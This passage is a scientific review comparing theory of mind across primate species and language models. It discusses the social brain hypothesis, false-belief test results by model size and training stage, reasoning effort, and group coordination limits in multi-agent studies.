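new prediction = old prediction + η × (opponent's last move − old prediction) − λ × (adjustment for the learner's own influence)

The numbers η and λ set the weight of each correction. The last term allows for the opponent reacting to the learner and depends on whether the learner sees the opponent as a partner or a rival. Devaine and colleagues call this a precursor of theory of mind, which seems fair, but the formula doesn't represent what the opponent believes. They found no strong evidence that any of the seven species used the models that do represent beliefs. Those models best explained the behavior of about 85% of human adults.

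### Stealing food from someone who can't see it

An earlier experiment got nearly the opposite result. In *Group Size Predicts Social but Not Nonsocial Cognition in Lemurs*, MacLean, Sandel and colleagues (2013) tested ten animals from each of six species, whose typical groups range from three in mongoose lemurs to about sixteen in ring-tailed lemurs. Lemur species with larger groups don't have larger brains, so researchers can separate the effects of group size from those of brain size.

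Each lemur chose between two pieces of food, with a person sitting behind each. Only one person could see her piece, and she snatched it away if the lemur came near. The lemurs went for the other piece 67.5% of the time when the person behind it had her back turned, and 62.1% of the time when both people sat in profile and one had the food behind her head. When the only difference was whether a headband covered a person's eyes or her mouth, they chose the safe piece 51.2% of the time, about chance.

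Species that live in larger groups scored higher, by 1.65 percentage points for each extra group member (p = 0.03, one-sided). Ring-tailed lemurs averaged 75%, while ruffed lemurs, which live in groups of about five, averaged 48%. Without the ring-tailed lemurs, the effect of group size was significant only in the turned-back condition. Brain size did not predict the scores, and if anything larger-brained species did worse.

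The same six species also had to get food out of a transparent cylinder by reaching round to the open end instead of bumping into the front. Neither group size nor brain size predicted success, and lemurs that were good at stealing were no better at this task. This is some evidence that living in larger groups goes with a specifically social skill rather than general intelligence.

The skill need not involve reading minds, though. A lemur could pass the first two versions by following the behaviour rule "food in front of a face is dangerous". The lemurs failed the headband version, where that rule doesn't work. MacLean and colleagues also point out that the lemurs mostly lived in groups typical of their species, so the ring-tailed lemurs may have learned the skill from their companions.

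Theory of mind might also depend on how tolerant a species is, not just on the size of its groups. Schwob, Bettle and colleagues (2025), in *Tolerant and despotic macaques show divergent temperament but similar theory of mind*, tested this in 40 Barbary macaques, which are relatively tolerant, and 60 rhesus macaques, which have steep hierarchies and fight more fiercely. The two species live in groups of similar size and have similar brains. They did about equally well at following a person's gaze and at anticipating what she would do based on what she had seen and wanted. The researchers left out false belief because they saw no evidence that macaques understand it, which shows that some specialists give little weight to the looking bias that Hayashi and colleagues reported.

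Species with bigger brains don't always do better on broader social tests either. *The lemur baseline* compares lemurs with monkeys and apes on a standard set of tasks, and reports that the lemurs did as well as the monkeys and better than the apes on its theory-of-mind scale.

### Self-control in 36 species

The largest comparison of species tested self-control, not social understanding. In *The Evolution of Self-Control*, MacLean, Hare and colleagues pooled results from 567 animals of 36 species, 23 of them primates. One of the two tests was the transparent cylinder. In the other, called A-not-B, an animal found food in the same container three times in a row, watched someone move the food to a different container, and then had to search the new container instead of the first.

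Among the primates, absolute brain volume explained 55% to 68% of the differences between species, depending on the test. The number of kinds of food in a species' diet also predicted its score, but group size did not. The link with brain volume has exceptions. The Asian elephant had the largest brain in the sample but the worst score on the A-not-B test. *High level of self-control ability in a small passerine bird* (Isaksson, Urhan and Brodin, 2018) reports that great tits pass the cylinder test 80% of the time, almost as often as apes, though their brains are a thousandth the size of a chimpanzee's.

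Many false-belief tests require self-control. In the cup game, a chimpanzee had to give up the banana and settle for the apple. A larger-brained species might do better at such a game just because it has more self-control, without understanding any more about its rival's beliefs. Comparing species on false-belief tests would therefore require a matched task that has the same temptation but doesn't involve tracking beliefs.

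Dunbar and Shultz (2025) reanalysed these data and others in *Self-control has a social role in primates*, and argue that the tests measure different abilities. A-not-B scores varied with group size and with the distance a group travels each day, while cylinder scores varied with fruit in the diet. Their explanation is that a group stays together only if its members can stop feeding when the others want to rest, and hold back from picking fights.

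This is plausible, but the analysis is weaker than the one it responds to. It shows which measures are correlated, but a third factor such as brain size could be driving all of them. It also doesn't correct for shared ancestry. Dunbar and Shultz justify this by saying earlier work, including the original study, found that ancestry made no difference to the results, but MacLean and colleagues reported that closely related species tended to have similar scores.

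### The limit at the fifth order

Researchers can also compare people with each other, but this requires a harder test than Sally-Anne, which nearly all adults pass. In 1998, Peter Kinderman, Robin Dunbar and Richard Bentall introduced one based on orders of intentionality, the number of nested mental states in a thought, including the thinker's own. For example, thinking that Sally believes the marble is in the basket involves two orders, and thinking that Tom suspects that Ines hopes that Sam believes that Ana wants to leave involves five.

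Lewis, Rezaie and colleagues (2011), in *Ventromedial prefrontal volume predicts understanding of others and social network size*, used a revised version. Volunteers read five stories of about 200 words, each about a social situation involving several people. After each story they marked 20 statements true or false. Ten were about mental states, from the second order to the sixth. The other ten each combined two to six facts from the story, to check whether mistakes came from forgetting it. The researchers turned each person's answers into a "fail point", a weighted average of performance across the five levels.

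According to Lewis and colleagues, adults can usually handle theory of mind up to the fourth or fifth order, and few do well at the sixth. Street, Siy and colleagues (2026) gave a similar test to language models in *LLMs achieve adult human performance on higher-order theory of mind tasks*, and they suggest that the brain's processing power sets the human limit at five orders.

The test is too coarse to measure any one person's limit precisely. Five stories give about ten statements per order, and someone who guessed every time would get at least seven out of ten right about 17% of the time. A fifth-order statement also has four clauses nested inside each other. The factual statements control for how much people have to remember, but not for this nesting. Street and colleagues cite evidence that people who manage higher orders are also better with nested grammar, so the limit may come partly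 from difficulty reading the sentence.

### Friends and frontal lobes

Lewis and colleagues also asked their 45 volunteers to list everyone they had been in touch with socially over the past 30 days. They listed about 37 people on average. Volunteers with a higher fail point tended to list more people (r = 0.254), but the correlation accounts for only about 6% of the variation in network size and is significant only on a one-sided test. Controlling for memory raised the correlation to 0.33.

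Brain scans showed that people with higher fail points had more grey matter, the tissue that contains most of the brain's nerve cell bodies, in several regions that researchers associate with theory of mind. Grey matter in part of the lower middle frontal lobe varied with both the fail point and the number of contacts. Lewis and colleagues chose a lenient statistical threshold to avoid missing real effects. Under a stricter threshold, only one region, near the left temporoparietal junction, was still significantly linked to the fail point, and only one to the number of contacts.

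In 2012, Joanne Powell, Dunbar and others proposed that a larger orbital prefrontal cortex, the part of the brain just above the eyes, allows more mind-reading, which allows more friends. They scanned 40 volunteers, who according to the University of Liverpool also listed their social contacts. People with a larger orbital prefrontal cortex had more contacts, and their ability to handle higher orders of mind-reading accounted statistically for the connection. But the researchers measured all three in the same people at about the same time, so the data would look much the same if a busy social life had improved people's mind-reading and enlarged the region.

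Other results make it unclear which friendships depend on mind-reading. James Stiller and Dunbar found in 2007 that mind-reading best explained how many people someone has in their innermost circle, usually about five. Memory better explained the size of the next circle, the one Lewis and colleagues measured. Hirashima and Igarashi counted 175 Japanese students' chats on a messaging app. Students who rated themselves better at understanding others had slightly more one-to-one chats (r = 0.15) but did not belong to more group chats or have more contacts in total. Extraversion predicted the number of one-to-one chats much better (r = 0.39).

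Another weakness of Lewis's and Powell's studies is that they counted only the contacts people listed themselves. In *Social brain volume is associated with in-degree social network size*, Kwak, Joo and colleagues (2018) studied older adults and counted ties in both directions. The volume of a person's orbitofrontal cortex and two other brain regions correlated with how many people named that person as a contact, but not with how many people that person named.

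### Macaques with more companions

An experiment on how social network size affects the human brain would have to assign people friends. A research colony of macaques came close to this, because the monkeys were housed according to veterinary needs and the demands of other research, and didn't choose how many companions they had. Sallet, Mars and colleagues (2011), in *Social network size affects neural circuits in macaques*, scanned 23 young adult monkeys that had been living in groups of one to seven for more than a year on average.

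Monkeys in larger groups had more grey matter in the amygdala, near the front of the prefrontal cortex, and in part of the temporal lobe that responds to faces and body movements. They averaged about 5% more grey matter in these areas for each additional companion. Activity in the temporal region was also more closely coordinated with that in the anterior cingulate cortex, which helps monkeys judge the value of social information.

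The 5% is probably too high, because the researchers calculated it only for places where they had already found an effect. They also had no scans from before the monkeys joined their groups, and assignment to groups was not strictly random. But it is hard to see why vets would have put monkeys with a larger temporal region into bigger groups, so the most likely explanation is that living with more monkeys changed their brains. *Social connections predict brain structure in a multidimensional free-ranging primate society* reports a link between social network size and the same part of the temporal lobe in macaques that choose their own companions.

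If a year or so in a larger group can enlarge parts of an adult monkey's brain, the human scans can't show that people have more friends because of the brains they started with. The macaque result also differs from the social brain hypothesis, which is about natural selection over millions of years, because these monkeys' brains changed within their own lifetimes and only in certain regions. Sallet and colleagues did not test whether the monkeys in larger groups understood others better. They found that, among 11 males, those with more grey matter near the affected prefrontal area tended to rank higher, but a monkey can rise in rank without attributing beliefs to anyone.

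### Does the hypothesis predict passing a false-belief test?

Keeping track of many companions is a different problem from understanding that one of them is mistaken. Dunbar and Shultz describe field experiments in which male hamadryas baboons held back from challenging a rival for his female if she showed a close interest in him, even when they knew they could beat him in a fight. Such a male takes account of a relationship between two other animals, but neither of them has to hold a false belief. A false-belief test requires only one other individual, and an animal with a single cunning rival could benefit from the ability it measures.

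So the prediction depends on what the extra brain tissue is supposed to do:

| What a larger brain mainly adds | False-belief test | Higher-order stories | Relationships |
|---|---|---|---|
| Memory for who gets on with whom | No change | No change | More |
| Capacity for nested mental states | A pass once the second order is within reach, then no further change | Higher limit | More |
| General learning and self-control | Better where the test involves temptation or a lot to remember | Somewhat better | Perhaps more |

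The human studies support the second row, but their correlations are small and the people in them can all pass a false-belief test. The self-control results support the third row, as does Devaine's experiment, though it included only seven species. The lemur results fit none of the rows, because the lemurs showed a social skill that increased with group size but not with brain size.

In its basic form, the hypothesis therefore predicts that primates with bigger brains have more relationships. Predicting that they will pass a false-belief test requires the further assumption that they manage those relationships by attributing beliefs. None of the comparisons between species has tested that assumption, because none included a false-belief test. One way to test it would be to show the King Kong films to gorillas, which have large brains and live in small groups, and to baboons, which have smaller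 brains and often live in much larger groups.

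## How false-belief scores change with model size and training

Primate species with different brain sizes also differ in diet, body and upbringing, so it is hard to tell what brain size does on its own. Language models allow a cleaner comparison, because developers often release one design in several sizes, trained on much the same text. If scale improves theory of mind, the larger versions should do better on false-belief tests. In Kosinski's tests, scores rose steeply from older models to GPT-4, but those models differed in training text and later tuning as well as size, and OpenAI has not published GPT-4's size.

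### Forty-one models

In *Language Statistics and False Belief Reasoning*, Trott, Taylor and colleagues (2026) tested 41 open-weight models from five families on 192 passages that Trott and other colleagues had written for an earlier study. In one passage, David puts wine in the garage and goes out for snacks, and Marta moves it to the fridge while he is gone. In the true-belief version, David watches her move it before he goes out. Both versions stop just before naming a place. The researchers marked a model correct if its log odds favoured the garage when David had missed the move and the fridge when he had watched it.

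In 14 of the 41 models, the log odds shifted reliably with what the character knew, always in the right direction. OLMo 2 with 13 billion parameters had the best score, 74.5%, and the average was 56.4%, not far above the 50% expected from guessing. The 613 people who each completed one passage got 82.7% right. Some of the other 27 models may have been slightly sensitive to the character's knowledge, because a weak effect would be hard to detect with passages from only 12 stories.

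Larger models did better, by about 8 percentage points for every tenfold increase in parameters. At that rate, a model with an average score would have to be some 2,000 times larger to match people. But size is a poor guide to any one model's score. Size, amount of training text and instruction tuning (further training to follow instructions) together explained only 44% of the variation in scores, and only size had a significant independent effect. OLMo 2 13B outscored models more than twice its size. In a supplementary test of seven bigger models, most with 70 billion parameters or more, scores ranged from 57.8% to 73.4%.

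None of these is a frontier model. Trott and colleagues left out the strongest commercial models because their developers don't disclose training details. GPT-6 Sol has since scored 92% on the simplest questions in You and colleagues' much more complicated stories, so 74.5% is not a limit for language models in general. Trott and colleagues' study is useful for showing how scale affects scores among models of known size.

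### The word "thinks"

Half of the passages end with a sentence like "David thinks the wine is in the", and half with one like "David goes to get the wine from the". The right answer is the same either way, but on average the models were more likely to name the garage after "thinks" than after "goes to get". This bias raises their scores when David missed the move and lowers them when he watched it. The bias was stronger in larger models.

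People have the same bias. Their odds of naming the original place were nearly three times as high after "thinks", which put them in the middle of the models' range. This is probably because a speaker who knows David is right would normally say that he "knows" where the wine is, so "thinks" suggests that he may be wrong. A model can learn this from ordinary text, where people often use "thinks" for doubtful or mistaken beliefs. The bias is a reasonable inference from the wording, but it should not prevail when the reader has just been told that David was watching.

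What the character knew, however, affected people's answers much more than any model's. Trott and colleagues conclude that word patterns could explain the "thinks" bias in people but not their sensitivity to what others know. The conclusion about sensitivity depends on which models were tested, because a stronger model might be as sensitive as people are.

### Better on false beliefs, worse on true ones

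Kouwenhoven, van der Meer and van Duijn (2026), in *Traces of Social Competence in Large Language Models*, gave the same passages to 17 open models and looked at true and false beliefs separately. These are their results for OLMo 2 in four sizes, before any instruction tuning:

| Passages | 1 billion parameters | 7 billion | 13 billion | 32 billion |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| False belief, "goes to get" | 25% | 4% | 54% | 83% |
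| False belief, "thinks" | 29% | 56% | 94% | 98% |
| True belief, "goes to get" | 77% | 100% | 90% | 75% |
| True belief, "thinks" | 75% | 69% | 19% | 35% |
| Average | 52% | 57% | 64% | 73% |

The average rises by about 14 points per tenfold increase in size, which is steeper than the trend across Trott's five families. Trott and colleagues tested the finished 13-billion model and calculated the probabilities slightly differently, which may be why they report a higher score for it. The rise in the average comes entirely from false beliefs, where accuracy rose from 27% in the smallest model to 91% in the largest. Accuracy on true beliefs fell from 76% to 55%. After reading that David watched the wine go into the fridge, the largest model still gave the garage a higher probability in about two-thirds of the "thinks" passages.

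The true-belief control suggests that much of the improvement on the false-belief passages came from a growing tendency to answer as if characters in such stories are mistaken. Without that control, the 32-billion model would seem to have almost mastered the test. This tendency can't explain all of the improvement, because the largest model still got 75% of the true-belief passages right when they didn't say "thinks". Its answers depended partly on what David had seen, but the word often outweighed that. Kouwenhoven and colleagues searched OLMo 2's training text and did not find the 192 passages, so the model had not memorised them, though it had probably been trained on other stories of the same type.

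They also tested directly whether the word "thinks" was responsible. In an instruction-tuned OLMo 2 with 7 billion parameters, they measured how the activations differed between the "thinks" and "goes to get" versions of the same passages. Adding this difference while the model read other passages without "thinks" raised its accuracy on false beliefs and lowered it on true ones. Subtracting the difference while the model read true-belief passages with "thinks" raised accuracy. They always calculated the difference from the other 11 stories, so it could not have carried details of the story they were testing.

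### Scores at each stage of training

The developers of OLMo 2 and the older Pythia models have released copies saved at many points during training. Rivière, Jones and Trott used these copies in *Developmental Trajectories of Situation Modeling and Mentalizing in Transformer Language Models* to see when models start to pass false-belief tests. The Pythia models were trained on about 300 billion tokens, and the OLMo 2 models on about four to five trillion.

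Every Pythia model stayed near chance, including the one with 12 billion parameters. So did the smallest OLMo 2 model, although it was trained on more than ten times as much text as any Pythia model. Only the OLMo 2 models with 7 and 13 billion parameters improved, and they did so late in the main stage of training. Improvement therefore seems to require both a large enough model and enough training text.

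Comparing Pythia with OLMo 2 doesn't isolate the effect of the amount of training text, because the two families also differ in design and in the kind of text they were trained on. Comparing earlier and later checkpoints of the same OLMo 2 model gives better evidence, because the design is constant. Trott and colleagues tested only finished models, and all the models in a family had usually been trained on similar amounts of text, which helps to explain why they found no separate effect of training text.

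Kouwenhoven and colleagues found that OLMo 2 did well on a grammar test within the first 1% of its training, but needed about an eighth of its training to score above chance on false-belief tests, and its false-belief scores fluctuated after that. An eighth of its training is hundreds of billions of tokens, vastly more language than a child hears before passing the Sally-Anne test at four. But children also learn from watching and dealing with people, so the comparison doesn't show that they are better at learning from language alone.

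Late in training, the 13-billion-parameter model's accuracy suddenly rose on false-belief passages without "thinks" and, at the same time, suddenly fell on true-belief passages with "thinks". One would expect this if the model was learning to favour the original place.

Rivière and colleagues checked this by asking about Marta instead of David. She moved the wine to the fridge herself, so she knows where it is. Yet given "Marta thinks the wine is in the", the model favoured "garage" over "fridge". This preference was stronger when David had missed the move, although that doesn't affect what Marta knows. The only other model that gave the wrong answer after "thinks" was a Pythia model about a thousandth of the size. GPT-4 had made a similar mistake in Shapira and colleagues' altered stories.

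The model could usually complete sentences about where the wine was at the start and at the end, and about who had moved it, so it hadn't simply lost track of the story. It learned to do this before it improved on false beliefs, as one would expect if keeping track of events is a step towards keeping track of beliefs. But it didn't reliably complete sentences about who had first put the wine in the garage, and tended to name Marta. Working out David's belief from the story requires knowing that he put the wine there, so the model's success with David seems to come partly from something other than working out his belief.

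### The same size with different scores

Street and colleagues, whose co-authors include Robin Dunbar, tested orders of intentionality instead of the basic false-belief story. They wrote seven new stories in the format that Lewis and colleagues had used, with true-or-false statements about mental states and about facts. Five models judged all the statements, and 29,259 people in Britain judged one each. One of the models, LaMDA, answered "true" every time. These are the percentages of correct answers for the others:

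| Statements | PaLM | Flan-PaLM | GPT-3.5 | GPT-4 | Adults |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Second order | 64 | 100 | 54 | 100 | 96 |
| Third order | 55 | 95 | 52 | 95 | 93 |
| Fourth order | 59 | 79 | 57 | 73 | 82 |
| Fifth order | 61 | 77 | 59 | 82 | 98 |
| Sixth order | 57 | 71 | 41 | 93 | 82 |
| All mental states | 59 | 84 | 52 | 89 | 90 |
| All facts | 60 | 94 | 63 | 94 | 98 |

Overall, GPT-4 did about as well as a majority vote of adults, which is more impressive than matching a typical adult. The researchers counted a statement as correct for humans if most of the people who judged it were right, so the human score would be close to 100% even if only 70% of people were right about each statement.

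GPT-4 scored 93% at the sixth order and adults scored 82%. The paper's summary says GPT-4 exceeded adults there, but the difference was not significant in the paper's own test. The adults' lead at the fifth order was significant (p = 0.012). Both comparisons rest on only 14 statements per order, which the researchers presented under four slightly different conditions and counted as 56 trials. At the fifth order, two or three statements that GPT-4 got wrong every time would account for most of the gap. The small number of statements may also explain why GPT-4 did much worse at the fourth order than at the sixth. Street and colleagues suggest instead that people use a new mental process from the fifth order upwards, and that GPT-4 may have learned this pattern from human writing. But adults scored 82% at both the fourth and the sixth order, so these results show no sign of the usual human limit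 at five.

The study's best comparison is between PaLM and Flan-PaLM. Both have 540 billion parameters and the same original training, but Google tuned Flan-PaLM to follow instructions. PaLM scored 59% on mental states and Flan-PaLM scored 84%, and the difference can't be due to size.

Tuning probably let Flan-PaLM use what PaLM could already work out from the stories. The gap between their scores doesn't show that tuning taught Flan-PaLM about minds, because tuning raised the score on facts even more, from 60% to 94%. PaLM had trouble with the format. It answered "true" 73% of the time when the options were given as "true or false", but only 47% of the time when they were given as "false or true". The order made almost no difference to Flan-PaLM.

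This may be why tuning had little effect in Trott and colleagues' study. The models only had to complete passages, which every language model learns to do first. When the researchers rephrased the passages as questions, the average score of instruction-tuned models rose from 59.4% to 62%, but the best models did not improve. Tuning can sometimes help with completion too. Rivière and colleagues found that it clearly improved OLMo 2 13B on false-belief passages without "thinks", where the wording gives no hint that David is mistaken.

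Street and colleagues suggest that the potential for theory of mind appears between the sizes of GPT-3.5 (175 billion parameters) and PaLM (540 billion), and that tuning then brings it out. The five models tested are too few, and differ in too many ways besides size, to establish a threshold. OpenAI has not disclosed GPT-4's size, so the paper relies on an outside estimate of 1.7 trillion parameters. Much smaller models can also learn to answer questions about nested beliefs. *Spontaneous High-Order Generalization in Neural Theory-of-Mind Networks* (2025) reports that accuracy on second- and third-order questions rose with size and levelled off above 80% at about a billion parameters.

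### Reasoning before answering

Many recent models improve by writing out their reasoning, which takes more computation but no extra parameters. Alibaba's Qwen3 models allow a fair test of this effect because the same model can answer with reasoning switched on or off. *To Think or Not To Think, That is The Question* compares two sizes of Qwen3 on three benchmarks. HiToM uses stories with deceptive characters and beliefs about other characters' beliefs, ToMATO uses conversations, and ToMBench covers many kinds of mental state.

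| Benchmark | 8 billion, off | 8 billion, on | 32 billion, off | 32 billion, on |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| HiToM | 55.8% | 48.1% | 58.6% | 68.0% |
| ToMATO | 70.5% | 64.8% | 73.2% | 71.4% |
| ToMBench | 67.4% | 72.9% | 75.4% | 77.5% |

The larger model did better in all six comparisons, by 3 to 20 points. Reasoning helped in three of six and hurt in the rest. OpenAI's o3 fell from 83.8% to 69.3% on HiToM when set to reason harder, and the study concludes that long deliberation hurts performance on complex tasks of this kind.

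A simpler explanation may be that many of DeepSeek-R1's responses on HiToM were cut off before they reached an answer. The researchers limited responses to 2,048 tokens wherever they could, which is roughly 8,000 to 10,000 characters of English, and the model's mistakes clustered at that length. When the researchers stopped the smaller Qwen3 after 1,500 tokens of reasoning and made it answer, its score on HiToM rose from 48.1% to 70.6%. This fits their view that too much reasoning does harm, but the score would also have risen if the model had been running out of tokens.

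Other results for reasoning models show the same trade-off between false and true beliefs as OLMo 2. De Haan and colleagues reprint scores that Hyunwoo Kim and others published in 2025, on a reworded version of the ToMi benchmark:

| Model | False belief | True belief | Average |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 38.5% | 80.5% | 59.5% |
| o3-mini, low effort | 62.5% | 65.5% | 64.0% |
| o3-mini, medium effort | 90.5% | 38.5% | 64.5% |
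| o3-mini, high effort | 99.5% | 28.5% | 64.0% |
| o1, low effort | 98.5% | 37.0% | 67.8% |
| o1, high effort | 97.0% | 49.0% | 73.0% |

More reasoning raised o3-mini's false-belief score from 62.5% to 99.5% but did not raise its average, because the model just became more likely to treat characters as mistaken. For the larger o1, more reasoning effort improved its true-belief score and barely changed its false-belief score. o1's gain on FANToM also looks more genuine. The strictest FANToM score requires a model to answer every question about a conversation correctly. GPT-4o did this 11% of the time and o1 at high effort 38%, while o3-mini never got above 2%.

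These models are now more than a year old. Slater and colleagues tested newer ones alongside two of Anthropic's older Haiku models, which were clearly worse than the rest at giving characters false beliefs. The Haiku models also did worse when the goal involved one character's belief about another character's belief, but the newer models did not. Progress between generations is therefore real and extends beyond answering questions. But the companies don't publish these models' sizes, so outsiders can't tell how much of the progress came from scale.

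### Beliefs or general ability

If scale improved theory of mind in particular, scores on questions about beliefs should rise faster than scores on similar questions about facts. Street and colleagues' results show little sign of this. GPT-4 beat GPT-3.5 by 36 points on mental states and by 31 on facts. Even that small difference may exist only because GPT-4 scored near 100% on facts, which left little room for a bigger gain.

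Other evidence also points towards general ability. In Ackerman's game, more capable models and newer models were better at judging what a teammate knew. De Haan and colleagues attribute most of the improvement since 2023 to models becoming more powerful in general. In experiments on models' internals by Sahin and colleagues and by Tsvilodub and colleagues, the parts linked to theory of mind also mattered for other tasks.

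Larger OLMo 2 models got worse at true beliefs, even though these are easier to work out because the character and the reader agree. General ability doesn't explain this change, which seems to be specific to beliefs, or at least to the way people write about them. But the change is a bias, and it raises the score on a standard false-belief test just as a better understanding of other minds would.

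## What the social brain hypothesis predicts for language models

The social brain hypothesis is about evolved brains and doesn't cover language models. In Dunbar's version, the number of neurons in a primate's neocortex limits how many relationships the primate can keep track of. A language model has no neocortex and usually no relationships, so to get a prediction about models, we have to make an assumption about what in a model corresponds to the neurons, the relationships or the evolutionary pressure. At least three predictions are possible, and any of them could be true without the others.

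| Prediction | Assumption it needs | What would count against it |
|---|---|---|
| Larger models can follow more deeply nested mental states | Parameters do for a model what neocortical neurons do for a primate | Larger models in the same family gain no more on deeply nested beliefs than on simple ones, or than on equally complicated facts |
| Training on social tasks produces theory of mind | Training shapes a model as natural selection shaped primates | Models trained with partners do no better on false-belief tests than models trained on equally hard tasks without partners |
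| More capable models can coordinate in larger groups | Coordinating with other agents taxes a model as relationships tax a primate | The limit is unrelated to capability, or disappears when the model stays the same and only the information it gets changes |

### Larger models and deeper nesting

Scores on basic false-belief stories tend to rise with the number of parameters, but partly because larger models more often assume that characters are mistaken. Testing the prediction about nested mental states requires harder questions, and most harder tests measure nesting only by the number of mental states named in the question. According to You et al., this count overstates how much a reader has to work out.

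Suppose Ana and Ben watch someone put a cake in the fridge. Ben leaves, and Ana sees someone move the cake to the cupboard. Where does Ana think Ben thinks it is? A reader has to separate Ana's own belief, which depends on the move, from her belief about Ben's, which depends on the cake being put in the fridge. If Ben had stayed, the move would determine both beliefs, and a reader who ignored Ben would still get the right answer. You et al. call the number of different events that determine the chain of beliefs its effective order. The question is the same in both stories, but the effective order is two in the first and one in the second.

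In one analysis of Hi-ToM, an existing benchmark, only 2.5% of the fourth-order questions had an effective order of four, and the average was about two. For 85% of the questions, the right answer was also the answer to a question about fewer people's beliefs, or was the place where the object ended up.

On questions whose effective order always matches the wording, the average accuracy of four leading models fell from 73.5% at the first order to 20.0% at the fourth. GPT-6 Sol, the best of them, scored 32.5% at the fourth. Human volunteers got 6.7% of the fourth-order questions right, but 41.7% of control questions that allowed a shortcut. They read only three stories and couldn't reread them, so 6.7% probably understates what people can do. Still, the gap between the two human scores raises doubts about the usual claim that people can manage about five orders, because that claim comes from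 tests that count the mental states in the wording.

These results show that deep nesting is hard for the best models, but they don't show that more parameters would help, because the two open models that You and colleagues tested on the same questions, Gemma 4 31B and Qwen3-32B, are almost the same size. You and colleagues also had models write down who saw each event and who knew that they had seen it, then used an ordinary program to look up the answers. On fifth-order questions about narratives, DeepSeek-V4-Pro's accuracy was 14% with step-by-step reasoning and 81% with this method. The program handled the nesting, so this isn't evidence that the model can think at the fifth order. But the model had evidently picked up most of the relevant facts without extra parameters. A better test of the prediction would give these questions to one family of models in several sizes, along with questions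 about facts that are equally hard to keep track of.

### Training with partners

The most direct test of whether social demands favour larger networks used networks far smaller than any language model. McNally, Brown and Jackson (2012), in *Cooperation and the evolution of intelligence*, simulated populations of 50 individuals, each with a network of up to twenty neurons between its inputs and its output. Every individual played every other in repeated games in which both do well by cooperating but each is tempted to cheat. Mutations could add or remove neurons, and an individual's chance of reproducing depended on

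fitness = average payoff per round − penalty for the number of neurons

Extra neurons could therefore spread only if their benefit outweighed the penalty for having them. Over 50,000 generations, selection for extra neurons was strongest when cooperation was becoming more common and many individuals were adjusting to what their partners did. In one of the two games, the spread of strategies that adjusted in this way also strengthened selection for more neurons, which fits the idea of a Machiavellian arms race.

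This supports the claim that social life can enlarge brains, but not that it produces theory of mind, since strategies like "do what your opponent did last time" respond only to behaviour. Social life also doesn't always favour larger networks. In *Shrunken Social Brains?*, simulated agents that evolved while interacting reached about the same neural complexity as solitary agents that had larger networks.

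Social training can teach a language model to infer an opponent's hidden persona. In *EpiAgent* (2026), a model with 3 billion parameters played bargaining and poker games against itself. Each player had a secret persona that affected how it negotiated or bet. Before every move, the model guessed its opponent's persona. Training alternated between rewarding good play and rewarding guesses that made the opponent's next move more predictable. The guesses became more accurate, although the model never received the correct answers.

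The researchers then replaced the model's guesses to test whether the guesses affected its play. In one of the two bargaining roles, the model's average reward was 0.009 with a random persona, 0.160 with its own guess and 0.197 with the true persona. The order was the same in the other bargaining role and in both poker roles, so the model was using its guesses, which is functional theory of mind in Riemer and colleagues' sense. But a persona is a fixed style of play, not a belief that can be false, so the result doesn't show that the model would do better on a false-belief test. *Small LLMs Do Not Learn a Generalizable Theory of Mind* (2025) reached the negative conclusion in its title for small models that were also trained by reinforcement learning.

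In *s3*, Jha, Faria and colleagues (2026) trained teams of four copies of a very small model, Qwen3-0.6B, on a task that required cooperation. Each agent received a secret number, and the team succeeded if any member submitted all four numbers in order. The agents had no assigned roles and chose when to send and read messages.

The four agents succeeded 93% of the time when they shared one reward, but 13% of the time when each earned a reward only for its own correct list. An agent that shares its number helps only its teammates, so under individual rewards more and more agents waited for others to share first, and many never shared. Teams that learned by imitating their own successful attempts reached 35%. By the end of training, every agent broadcast its number exactly once in about 80% of the teams with a shared reward.

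A shared goal taught these agents to cooperate, but an agent can follow the rule "send your number once, then wait until you have heard from everyone" without considering what any teammate knows. Jha and colleagues did not measure theory of mind, but they suggest, as a next step, training agents to track what their partners know.

### What happens when the team grows

Jha and colleagues also tested the trained teams with up to sixteen agents. With eight agents, the teams with a shared reward still succeeded more than twenty times as often as the imitators. They kept an advantage up to twelve agents, but every kind of team struggled at sixteen.

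Part of the reason is simple arithmetic. Suppose each message arrives correctly with probability 0.95, meaning that one agent sends it and another reads it and records it properly. An agent in a group of N needs N − 1 messages, so its chance of hearing from everyone is

0.95³ ≈ 0.86 in a group of four

0.95¹⁵ ≈ 0.46 in a group of sixteen

To get back to 86% in the larger group, each message would have to arrive 99% of the time.

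The team's chances are better than this, because only one member needs the full list. Suppose every failure is a broadcast that reaches nobody. The team can survive one such failure, since the agent whose broadcast failed still has its own number and has heard all the others. The chance of at most one failure is about 99% with four agents and 81% with sixteen. The teams of sixteen probably struggled because messages also became less reliable as the group grew. If everyone broadcasts once, the number of deliveries rises from 12 to 240, and each agent must handle five times as many messages within the same token allowance.

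A limit like this would affect any agent that sometimes makes mistakes, however large its network. A more capable model might make fewer mistakes and so work in a larger group, even if it understood its teammates no better.

### The largest group that can agree

De Marzo, Castellano and Garcia (2025) looked for a Dunbar's number for language models in *AI Agents Can Coordinate Beyond Human Scale*, an early study first posted in 2024. Half the agents in a group start with one of two meaningless opinions, such as "k", and half with the other. At each step, one agent sees a list of everyone else's opinions and chooses which to support. The agents have no memory and no reason to prefer either opinion. The study tests whether they all end up agreeing.

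For nearly every model, the probability of choosing an opinion followed the same curve:

P = ½ [1 + tanh(βm)]

Here m is the share of agents who hold that opinion minus the share who don't, and β measures how strongly the model follows the majority. If 60% hold the opinion, m is 0.2. With β = 1, an agent chooses that opinion just under 60% of the time, so the majority doesn't grow. With β = 3, an agent chooses it 77% of the time, so the majority keeps growing.

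For the whole group to agree in a reasonable time, β has to be above roughly half the natural logarithm of the group's size, which is about 2.0 for 50 agents and 3.5 for 1,000. For most models β fell as the group grew, and agreement became impractical at about 30 agents for Llama 3 70B, 80 for GPT-4o and 1,000 for GPT-4 Turbo. Claude 3.5 Sonnet's β was still well above the threshold at 1,000 agents, the largest size tested. The size limit tended to be higher for models that scored higher on MMLU, a multiple-choice exam covering 57 subjects.

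De Marzo and colleagues compare this with the link between neocortex ratio and group size in primates, and they plot humans at a limit of about 200 on their graph. But no humans did the task, and Dunbar's number concerns lasting relationships, which agents without memory can't have. Joining a majority also doesn't require attributing beliefs to anyone. The limit doesn't simply rise as models advance, since GPT-4o was newer than GPT-4 Turbo but had less than a tenth of its limit.

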